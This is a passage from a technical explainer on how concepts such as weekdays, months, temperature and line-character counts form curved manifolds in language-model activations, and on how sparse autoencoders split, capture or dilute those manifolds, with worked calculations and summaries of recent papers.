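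The faster waves are large enough to matter, however. If σ is 0.5, a quarter of a year, then a₂ is 56% of a₁. For many evenly spaced dates, the flat circle then holds only about 54% of the variation, and the rest bends the loop out of the plane. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows this kind of bending in three-dimensional plots of Mistral's weekday and month circles. Years do not form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, which Karkada and colleagues found in both word embeddings and language models.

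They also deleted every association between two months from the table and trained embeddings on what was left. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words like "ski" and "beach" provide enough information to order the months. The proofs apply only to word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that their shapes match the predictions.

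Modell and colleagues suggest why a curve might be useful to a model. Suppose z measures temperature from 0 (freezing) to 1 (burning). If the vectors lie on a straight line, any weighted sum of their coordinates can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant as z increases. If the model stores (z, z²) instead, weights of 4 and −4 give 4z − 4z², which is 0 at both extremes and 1 at z = 0.5. A later layer can therefore detect mild weather with a single weighted sum.

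They also argue that distance along a curve can match distance in the concept. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the two distances had a correlation of 0.97. For years in GPT-2, the match was poor until they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. The correlation then rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model may plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but the researchers chose the logarithm after the simpler scale had failed, so it needs testing on another model.

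### A circle made from twelve separate concepts

Word statistics could also produce a circle in a model that doesn't represent the time of year as a single quantity. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) generated twelve one-dimensional features correlated in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to rise and fall together. They then trained small networks to compress the twelve numbers and reconstruct them. With fewer than six dimensions, networks with a ReLU arranged the twelve feature directions in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve they gave each feature its own dimension.

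They repeated this with real text. Each input was a list of 10,000 yes-or-no entries recording which words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network compressed the list to 1,000 numbers. The directions for the twelve months again formed a circle. Overlap between directions helped here, although the usual account of superposition treats it only as a source of errors. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of one was evidence for the other. With enough extra dimensions, the circle disappeared and the months' directions became nearly perpendicular.

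Prieto and colleagues call the months in this network presence-coding features, because each one records whether a word is present. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude, that a weighted sum can recover. They trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The network learned a map, and correlations between cities couldn't explain this structure because no pair of cities appeared twice.

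The irreducibility test can't distinguish an angle with twelve values from twelve yes-or-no features squeezed into a plane, with one active at a time. Both can produce the same twelve points on a circle, and the test measures only how the vectors are spread out. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. Shi and colleagues conclude that a shape has to be interpreted together with the training objective and the statistics of the features, and that nobody knows how common multi-dimensional representations are.

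The plots can also make a shape look cleaner than it is. In a template such as "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", only the temperature varies much, so the top principal components are bound to show it. The GPT-2 circles did not rely on a template, but Engels and colleagues displayed the components that showed a circle most clearly, usually the second and third. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Karkada and colleagues also showed mathematically that waves appear whenever similarity depends only on distance around a cycle. A ring in a plot is therefore good evidence of a cyclic order, but it doesn't show that the model stores an angle.

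### How to tell the two apart

Intermediate values are limited evidence for a curve, because separate features can produce them too. If "very late on Monday" makes a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature each half active, the resulting vector falls midway along the straight line between the two days, at 90% of the circle's radius, while a true angle would keep it on the circle. For neighbouring months the midpoint is at 97% of the radius, a gap that would be hard to distinguish from noise. Sweeping the angle is also limited evidence. When Engels and colleagues tried points all over the plane in Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, but seven separate detectors, each responding most strongly to its own direction, would also divide the plane into seven wedges.

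A better experiment would place the vector partway from Monday to Tuesday and ask the model for the time instead of the name of the day. If the model stores an angle, its answer should be a late hour, whereas a mixture of two yes-or-no features would not favor any hour. Temperature and color are easier to test than weekdays because ordinary text already contains many intermediate values.

Removing parts of the vector can also provide evidence. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the two map coordinates in the city network, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing only those two reduced it to 22%. The weekday patching resembled the first test, since it kept the plane and averaged out the rest. The equivalent of the second test would be to remove the plane and keep everything else. If the model could still identify the day, the days would probably have separate directions as well.

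The most convincing evidence would be a later computation that relies on positions along the curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, addition relies on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, not on the month circle. Specific neurons write the sum onto these three circles, and changing the angles on them changes the answer. Karkada and colleagues cite another good candidate, a curve that a language model uses to decide when to start a new line.

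## What shattering means, and how it differs from capture and dilution

Goodfire introduced the shattering claim on May 7, 2026, with an example about rhyme. The company had found a manifold in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire listed the 23 SAE features that reconstruct it, with automatic labels that included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and descriptions of triangles. Goodfire concluded that SAE features tend to "shatter" manifolds "into many small and apparently-unrelated pieces", which hides what the whole manifold represents.

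These pieces look more related when one reads the whole list. Seventeen of the 23 labels mention words or fragments containing the letters "or", so a reader would probably suspect a common theme, although they might guess it was spelling rather than sound. Only five labels, such as the one about triangles, have no visible connection with the rhyme.

### The argument behind the claim

The post doesn't set out its argument in steps, but the claim seems to need four premises:

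1. Some concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces.
2. Each SAE feature has a single, straight direction.
3. Sparsity leads an SAE to use different features for different regions of a curve.
4. A label for one feature describes only its own region, so someone who reads the labels one at a time misses the whole.

Line breaks provide better evidence for curved concepts than weekdays do. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe can read this count almost perfectly, but the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to hold 95% of their variation. Changing the position within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Some attention heads compare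 the count with the line width by rotating one curve into alignment with another, so the model's computation depends on the curves' shape.

Other computations may not need the curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a Qwen model places numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single direction. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) asks what the rest of the geometry does if one direction is enough for comparison. For comparing numbers, an SAE feature along the right direction would miss little that matters.

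Features are straight by construction, because each can only add a multiple of its direction, but several together can follow a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count in the dictionary of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. For most counts, two of the ten are active. For example, one is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. Together, the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out more generally that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry somewhere in its code, so the important question is whether people can understand how the code organizes it.

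*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives direct evidence that sparsity can divide up a curve. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle tiled it, with each feature firing on its own arc. This happened with 4, 8 and 24 features, and more features lowered the loss slightly. When the points also varied in their distance from the origin, the SAEs stopped tiling the manifold and the loss levelled off early. Whether sparsity divides up a real concept may therefore depend on whether the concept varies in strength as well as position. Tiling may also have causes other than the SAE's sparsity. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the image model InceptionV1, SAE features each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, but so do the model's own neurons.

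T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which looked for the character count in open models, supports the premise about labels. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires most strongly about 62 characters into a line, and the 20 most position-sensitive features peak at points across almost the entire 150-character line. Automatic labels often missed that these features track position. Yet when the researchers projected the model's average vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features' directions, the curve remained almost intact.

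Sometimes the labels make the connection clearer. Goodfire's second post on the subject shows a temperature manifold with a feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Anyone who read the two labels together would see that both concern temperature.

### A sum of points on manifolds

To define shattering exactly, one needs to separate the part of an activation vector that comes from the curved concept from everything else. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the model described earlier, which they call the additive mixture of manifolds:

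h = sum of mᵢ over the concepts i in S, with each mᵢ on its manifold Mᵢ

Here h is the activation vector, and S is the small set of concepts present. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, one term would be a point on the weekday circle and another a point on the temperature curve. The embedding dimension kᵢ of each manifold Mᵢ is much smaller than the dimension of h. Bhalla and colleagues use this model as a working hypothesis and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

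Many older methods for finding manifolds assume that each data point belongs to only one manifold, so they can sort the points into groups. The vector for a cold Tuesday belongs to two, one for weekdays and one for temperatures, so separating these manifolds requires sorting the SAE's features instead of the vectors.

A dictionary of directions has an advantage over a dictionary of typical points because directions can be added together. If a text mentions both a weekday and a month, a typical point represents only one of the 84 combinations. With directions, the weekday features can be the same whatever the month.

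### Three ways to cover a circle

For a manifold with embedding dimension k, Bhalla and colleagues define compact capture (their term is subspace capture) as follows. There must be a fixed group of at most k features such that, for every point m on the manifold,

‖m − (f₁d₁ + … + fₖdₖ)‖ ≤ ε

The activations f₁ to fₖ change from point to point, but the group stays the same. The number ε is the largest error allowed.

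In shattering, the sets of features active at different points are nearly disjoint. Each feature covers its own patch of the manifold, so a larger manifold needs more features even if k stays the same. In dilution, the active sets overlap a lot, but no group of k or fewer features can reconstruct the whole manifold. Several features cover each region, and the total number of features is often about ten times k. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

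A circle lies in a plane, so this definition allows at most two features to capture it, but two are enough only if activations can be negative. Two directions with positive activations can reach only the wedge between them, which covers a quarter of the circle if the directions are at right angles. Fel and colleagues similarly point out that the features of any encoder that uses a ReLU reach a cone rather than the full flat space. Without negative activations, covering a plane takes at least three directions, and covering a k-dimensional space takes at least k + 1. The definition's limit of k is therefore one too low for a circle centred on the origin, although Bhalla and colleagues also test groups of up to k + 2 features.

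The table shows an example of each regime for a circle of radius 1. The capture example uses three directions at 120° to one another, as in the earlier superposition example, and the other two use eight directions at 45° intervals. If θ is the position on the circle and a is the angle of a feature's direction, the activations are:

- 1 + ⅔ cos(θ − a) for capture;
- cos(θ − a) for the nearest feature only, for shattering;
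- ½ cos(θ − a) wherever this is positive, for dilution.

| Regime | Each feature fires on | Active at 10° | Active at 100° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | the whole circle | 0° (1.66), 120° (0.77), 240° (0.57) | 0° (0.88), 120° (1.63), 240° (0.49) |
| Shattering | an arc of 45° | 0° (0.98) | 90° (0.98) |
| Dilution | an arc of 180° | 315° (0.29), 0° (0.49), 45° (0.41), 90° (0.09) | 45° (0.29), 90° (0.49), 135° (0.41), 180° (0.09) |

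In the capture example, moving from 10° to 100° around the circle changes only the feature strengths. In the shattering example, a different feature becomes active instead. In the dilution example, two of the four active features stay on and two new ones replace the others. Capture and dilution reconstruct the circle exactly in these examples, while shattering leaves about 5% of its variance unexplained.

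The capture example isn't as sparse as it could be. Equal activations along its three directions cancel out, so an SAE could subtract the smallest activation from all three without changing the reconstruction, leaving two features active at most points on the circle. If a shared component lifts the circle out of a plane through the origin, equal activations no longer cancel, and all three features can stay active around the whole circle.

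### When good reconstruction implies capture

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a subspace recovery theorem, which gives conditions under which low reconstruction error leads to capture. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign. The conditions are:

- the manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional space;
- the dictionary contains k features whose directions span exactly that space;
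- μ < 1/(2k − 1);
- the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An ideal sparse decoder using this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The proof starts from the fact that the k directions can reproduce each point in exactly one way. If the SAE's code also reproduces the point to within λ, the difference between the two codes must decode to a vector of length at most λ. Directions with little overlap can't cancel one another well, so any features outside the group of k must have small total activation, and dropping them adds only a small error.

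The limit on overlap gets stricter as k grows. It is 1/3 for a circle (any two directions must be more than about 70° apart) and 1/11 for the six-dimensional character-count curve. The limit applies to the whole dictionary, so two similar features about dogs would violate it even if the manifold had nothing to do with dogs. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right k features, so it doesn't show that training will find them.

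The biggest gap, which Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge, is between the ideal decoder and the trained encoder. Their ideal decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that repeatedly picks the direction closest to what is still unexplained and then refits all the strengths. A trained encoder doesn't search this way, and its ReLU rules out the negative strengths that the search can use. An SAE with positive activations needs three features in the plane to represent a circle centred on the origin, and by the lower bound given earlier, two of them must overlap by at least 0.5. That exceeds the limit of 1/3, so the theorem doesn't cover such an SAE even for this simple curve.

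An experiment on artificial data suggests that the gap can be large in practice. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on data points that were each the sum of a few directions from a known set of 256 in a 64-dimensional space. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 directions. In the best of ten settings, an average of only 3.6% of the true directions closely matched an SAE feature. The share of features that the SAEs activated was also 10 to 28 times the share of true directions present. Doubling the training in one setting made almost no difference.

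These SAEs used the older L1 design, and the data contained only straight directions. About eight directions were usually active at once, and any 256 directions in 64 dimensions overlap too much for the theorem's condition to hold with k = 8. Plascencia presents the result as a measurement of what trained SAEs achieve, not as proof that recovery is impossible.

### Telling the regimes apart by which features fire together

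On real activations, nobody knows in advance which features belong to a manifold, but the regimes should leave different patterns in which features fire together. Simple correlations can mislead here, because two features may fire together only because each tends to fire with a third. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature has a state s, which is +1 if it fires and −1 if it is silent, and the probability of a pattern of states is proportional to

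exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all features)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two features when the states of all the others are held fixed. Under that condition,

4Jᵢⱼ = ln[P(both fire) × P(neither fires) / (P(only i fires) × P(only j fires))]

so J is positive if the two tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent.

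To summarize a group of features, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings over all pairs:

ρ = (number of positive pairs − number of negative pairs) / number of pairs

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | about k | nearly all positive | ρ ≥ τ |
| Shattering | much larger than k | nearly all negative | ρ ≤ −τ |
| Dilution | much larger than k | mixed | between −τ and τ |

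The threshold τ can be any number above 0 and up to 1, so the boundaries are partly a matter of choice. For example, if neighbouring features among the ten character-count features overlap and no others do, 9 of the 45 pairs are positive and 36 are negative, which gives a score of −0.6. That is a shattering score if τ is 0.5 but a dilution score if τ is 0.7. It is also unclear whether ten features are "much" more than six dimensions.

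The choice of inputs can also affect the score. In the dilution example above, with each pair considered separately, 8 of the 28 pairs are positively linked, 8 are independent and 12 are negatively linked, for a score of −0.14. If half of the inputs had nothing to do with the circle, the score would be 0.43, because two features being inactive on the same inputs also counts toward a positive link. The full Ising model should reduce this effect by holding the other features fixed, but it may not remove it.

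Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst regime for interpretability because it leaves a mixed pattern of couplings. Capture and shattering both leave a consistent pattern, which makes it easier to group the features afterwards.

### Two meanings of "shatter"

The sources use "shattering" inconsistently. Goodfire's first post uses it to mean breaking a manifold into pieces that look unrelated, whether or not they overlap. The second post, two weeks later, uses it only when each point has its own feature, and reports that SAEs trained on real networks show dilution.

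Bhalla and colleagues' paper doesn't use the term consistently either. Its definition requires nearly disjoint sets of active features, but a caption for the synthetic experiments uses "shattered" for SAEs with very small sparsity budgets, whose features are "broadly shared" among unrelated groups. That is almost the opposite of each feature having its own patch. The paper also classifies real SAEs with overlapping features as diluted, then shortly afterward describes a "shattering effect" in them. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, avoid the problem by summarizing Bhalla and colleagues' finding as SAEs "tiling" manifolds.

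From here on, "shattering" is meant only in the strict sense of tiling by features that almost never fire together. "Loose shattering" means breaking a manifold into pieces in any way that hides the connection between them. A diluted manifold can be shattered loosely but not strictly, so Goodfire's two posts don't contradict each other.

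## Why training favours many small pieces

The training loss has no term for the number of features in an SAE's dictionary. It includes only the reconstruction error and, in some designs, a penalty on the strength or number of the features that fire. On a curve, adding features can lower this loss even when the existing ones already span the right space. An SAE can therefore end up using eight or 24 features for a circle, although three directions are enough to reconstruct it.

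### The saving on a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with N feature directions of length 1 spaced evenly around it. Neighbouring directions are then δ = 2π/N apart. If two neighbours may fire together, they can reconstruct every point between them exactly. For a point at an angle φ from one direction and δ − φ from the other, the activations are

sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ

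Their sum, cos(φ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2), is the point's L1 cost. It is 1 when the point lies on one of the directions and highest halfway between them. The average over the gap is

(2/δ) × tan(δ/2)

The penalty can never fall below 1, because directions of length 1 can't produce a vector of length 1 if their activations add up to less than 1.

Now suppose that only one feature may fire, as in a TopK SAE with a budget of one. The nearest feature does best. If it is at an angle θ from the point, its ideal activation is cos θ and the squared error is sin² θ, which averages

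1/2 − (N/4π) × sin(2π/N)

| Directions | Mean L1 cost, two neighbours may fire | Mean squared error, only one may fire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 |

Extra features always help, but the benefit shrinks quickly. For large N, both columns are about 3.3/N² above their limits, so doubling the number of features removes three quarters of the remaining excess. If λ is 0.1, going from 4 to 24 features lowers the average penalty from 0.127 to 0.101.

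JumpReLU's penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, and adding directions lowers the loss more under this penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per active feature, the lowest possible loss falls from about 0.17 with 4 directions to 0.11 with 24, because one feature is then accurate enough to replace two.

These figures assume ideal activations, which a real encoder may not produce. With more than four directions, the ideal activation in the two-neighbour case has a sharp peak at the feature's own direction, while a weighted sum followed by a ReLU gives a rounded peak. But when Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with ordinary ReLU encoders on a circle, tiling still lowered the loss.

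The calculation explains why there are many pieces better than it explains how much they overlap. With 24 features and two active at a time, only 24 of the 276 pairs ever fire together. This gives a coupling score of about −0.83, close to strict shattering. Goodfire reports dilution in SAEs trained on real networks, so something the calculation leaves out must add the overlap.

### When splitting stops

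Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a similar result for a concept that fills a sphere of any dimension. They show that even when a set of perpendicular directions already spans the concept's space, adding any other direction in that space lowers the best achievable L1 loss, provided λ isn't too large. This happens because shrinkage leaves an error along each axis, and a diagonal feature can correct several of these errors at once. Their proof allows negative activations, so the pressure to add features doesn't come only from the ReLU.

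*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) argues that, with an unlimited dictionary, the loss is lowest when this splitting gives every point a feature of its own. If two features with different directions fire on a point, a single feature aimed straight at the point could reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. Points can share a feature only if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's learned offset b.

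Dorrell also shows that, under the L1 loss given earlier, another feature can help only if some point's reconstruction error is longer than λ/2. On the circle, points between two active neighbours have an error of (λ/2)/cos(δ/2), which is always longer than λ/2. With 24 features the excess is less than 1%, but no finite number of features removes it on an unbroken circle. Seven exact weekday points would need at most seven features, but real weekday vectors also vary with context, so they lie on many more rays.

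Dorrell's theory leaves out the encoder but still makes predictions about trained SAEs. For example, no feature in an optimal dictionary fires only when another is active. Dorrell tested conditions like this on a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like the training data, but did find violations on French, German and computer code. This suggests that the theory applies at least partly to trained SAEs, although an SAE can pass the test without having an optimal dictionary.

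### Competition for a limited dictionary

A real dictionary is finite, so each extra piece of a circle uses up a feature that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from research on how neural networks improve with size to work out how an SAE would divide its features. In this model, training chooses the number of features nᵢ for each concept to minimize

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

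where pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it with nᵢ features, and the numbers of features add up to N. The model assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular spaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

If every concept is a single direction, its first feature brings the whole improvement and a second brings nothing. An SAE with N features then learns the N most common concepts. A manifold is different because its loss can keep falling as it gets more features. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each manifold is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

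N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so the number of concepts per feature falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological, because common manifolds absorb most of the features while rarer concepts get none.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's features. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold and α was 0.5. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. Comparing marginal gains gives the same figure. The nth piece of the manifold reduces the loss by about β/n^(1+β), and learning the ith concept reduces it by 1/i^(1+α). If β is 0.05, the two are equal when the manifold has about 97 million features and the SAE has learned about 3 million concepts.

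A circle takes up far fewer features because its excess loss falls as 1/n², so each further piece soon barely reduces the loss. Under this model, with an L1 penalty of 0.1, a circle that occurs a million times as often as the rarest concept learned would get only about 90 features. Weekdays might therefore be split into many pieces without crowding out many other concepts. The danger comes from manifolds with more dimensions. On spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

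### Are real SAEs in this regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of most manifolds. They tried to estimate α from how quickly firing rates fall from the most to the least active features in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because the slope in their model is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and rule out the pathological regime. Firing rates are also a poor guide to concept frequencies if the SAE has already split or combined the concepts. They also mention a more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, that puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

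They think the strongest evidence against the pathological regime comes from spheres whose points lie at varying distances from the origin, between 0.5 and 2. On these spheres, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. Real concepts vary in strength, so this may be the more realistic case.

Variation in strength probably matters because of the encoder, since one set of thresholds can't tile the circle neatly at every radius. To fire on only a narrow arc, a ReLU feature needs a high threshold. Suppose 24 features each fire within 15° of their own direction when the radius is 1, which requires a threshold of cos 15°, or 0.97. At radius 0.5, no feature fires. At radius 2, each fires within about 61°, so eight or nine are active at once. The L1 penalty alone doesn't seem to explain why strength matters, because doubling a vector's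 length doubles the penalty however many directions there are, so tiling should reduce it by the same percentage at any length.

Michaud and colleagues also checked real dictionaries for features with nearly identical directions, which fine tiling should produce. They found few in Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in SAEs for the image model InceptionV1, though some may have been plain duplicates.

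This is good evidence against very fine tiling in that layer, but weak evidence against coarser tiling. If features tile a circle evenly, neighbouring features have a similarity above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 features. With eight features, the similarity would be 0.71, which wouldn't stand out. A dictionary can therefore be far from the pathological regime and still break weekdays or temperatures into pieces that mislead someone who reads the labels.

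### Every encoder assumes a geometry

The problem with thresholds and radius is an example of a more general one. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE can give a concept its own feature only if the concept's vectors fill a region whose shape the encoder can mark out.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a feature has to score higher than most other features, so whether it fires on a vector depends mainly on the vector's angle rather than its length. This suggests that variation in strength may not stop TopK SAEs from tiling. Michaud and colleagues' published tests of this effect used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

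Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption with clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin but not the nearer ones. ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a far cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) but scored no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK features were mediocre on both.

The second test compared five clusters that occupied spaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, and it used the same number of features for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the higher-dimensional clusters. A single fixed k is therefore a poor fit for a model that represents both circles and higher-dimensional concepts.

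*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also introduces an SAE called SpaDE, which chooses features by distance from learned points instead of by direction and can vary the number of active features. Its best features scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, which the paper attributes mostly to SpaDE tiling concept manifolds. Tiling helps if the aim is a feature that never fires on the wrong concept, but someone who wants to see a whole curve would still have to put the tiles together. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE's features can become too specialized, and present SpaDE as an example of designing for a known geometry rather than as the best SAE for every purpose.

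### A loss that ignores neighbours

The loss also treats each activation vector separately. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue that this is one reason SAE features for images have gaps. An image model divides a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes an activation vector for each. A feature for grass may fire on most of a lawn but miss some patches, where other features fire instead.

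An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over patches. Shuffling an image's patches and their codes together leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't favour a feature that covers a connected region over one that covers scattered patches. The loss therefore assumes that the codes of different patches are independent. Activations in DINOv2, an image model, violate this assumption, since a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image did.

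Mencattini and colleagues' alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for details. Extra loss terms encourage neighbouring patches to have similar smooth parts and contrasting local parts. They compared it with four ordinary designs on artificial images with known concepts, using 300 settings for each design. On average, it recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 comparisons (96%). Its reconstruction was worse than that of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK in every comparison, but always better than that of JumpReLU.

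On DINOv2, the F1 score of the best TopK features for labeled object classes rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. A measure of whether patches in the same region have similar codes rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Explained variance fell by 0.11 for the broadest spatial patterns and by 0.37 for the finest.

The shuffling argument shows that the loss doesn't discourage fragments, but not that it favours them. Better evidence that the independence assumption is at fault comes from the artificial images, where adding the spatial terms to an otherwise identical two-part SAE raised the F1 score by up to 6.9 percentage points. In the main comparisons, Spatial-SAE's encoder also uses neighbouring patches, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

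The study concerns images, and its fragments are holes in a region of a picture rather than arcs of a curved concept. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) had already made the independence argument for text, where the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The independence assumption matters most for concepts that change gradually through a text, such as the number of characters since the last line break. The loss has no term linking the code for 40 characters to the code for 45, even if the two counts occur on consecutive tokens. But the assumption can't fully explain tiling, because the circle calculation doesn't involve a sequence.

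### Would a larger dictionary or a looser budget help?

A larger dictionary would probably not fix the problem. Under an L1 penalty it allows more pieces, and Dorrell's result gives no size at which they merge again. Peng and colleagues found that a general feature can return in a larger dictionary, but that feature would not put the pieces of a curve back in order. A much smaller dictionary would cut curves less finely, but it would also lose rarer concepts and reconstruct the rest less accurately.

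Size also becomes a less effective way to reduce the error when the activations are curved. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured reconstruction in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Layers with more strongly curved activations gained less from a larger dictionary, and one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the 9B model. (They measured the shape of all the activations at a layer, not of individual concepts, and the larger SAEs had different training budgets.)

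They then trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds to separate the effects of curvature and intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew from 256 to 4,096 features, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

Changing the sparsity setting can have a larger effect, depending on the design. With an L1 penalty, a smaller λ reduces the advantage of tiling, but on an unbroken circle some advantage remains for any λ above zero. TopK doesn't penalize activation strength, so once k allows two features to be active for a circle, three well-placed directions reconstruct it perfectly and a fourth can't improve the result.

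Dalili and Mahdavi show how quickly the required number of features can grow when the budget is too small. For a concept that fills part of a sphere in d dimensions, with at most k active features and k below d, the number needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

If d is 8, halving the error multiplies this bound by 128 for k = 1, by 8 for k = 2 and by 2 for k = 4. At k = 8, eight perpendicular directions are enough if activations can be negative. The bound applies to a circle but not to a thin curve that winds through many dimensions, like the one representing the character count, because such a curve fills only a tiny part of the sphere.

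They found a similar jump in TopK SAEs trained on artificial data. When they cut the total budget of active features from 64 to 32, the number of features accounting for 90% of a 16-dimensional concept's reconstruction rose from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional concepts, the number stayed at about eight. The figures of 32 and eight are about twice the concept's dimension, as in Michaud and colleagues' spheres of varying radius.

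In public SAEs with budgets of 50 or 100 active features, all the concepts in an activation vector share that budget. If a circle has 24 features, activating one leaves an average squared error of 0.006. Activating a second would remove at most that much error, while a feature for another concept could capture something the SAE would otherwise miss entirely. Training can therefore favour tiling even when the budget, k, is far larger than the dimension of any single concept.

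A very large budget removes this competition, but also the reason to use few features for each point. The TopK loss doesn't favor one small group that covers the whole curve over many overlapping groups that reconstruct it equally well. The right budget depends on how many concepts are present and how many dimensions each has, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Block sparsity avoids part of this problem by counting a whole group of directions as one active unit.

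## What trained autoencoders do to known manifolds

The calculations for a circle suggest that an SAE will split a manifold into many small pieces, but they assume ideal activations and mostly consider one manifold at a time. A real SAE has a trained encoder and must represent many concepts with a limited number of features. Bhalla and colleagues tested such SAEs first on artificial data, where they knew every manifold exactly, and then on a language model.

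### Forty-eight known shapes

The artificial data used eight types of shape: line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, helices, Möbius strips (bands with a half-twist), tori (doughnut surfaces) and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets). Six versions of each made 48 manifolds. The researchers placed each manifold in its own randomly oriented flat subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of random points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on 2 million data points, using nine limits between 3 and 25 active features, and tested them on another million.

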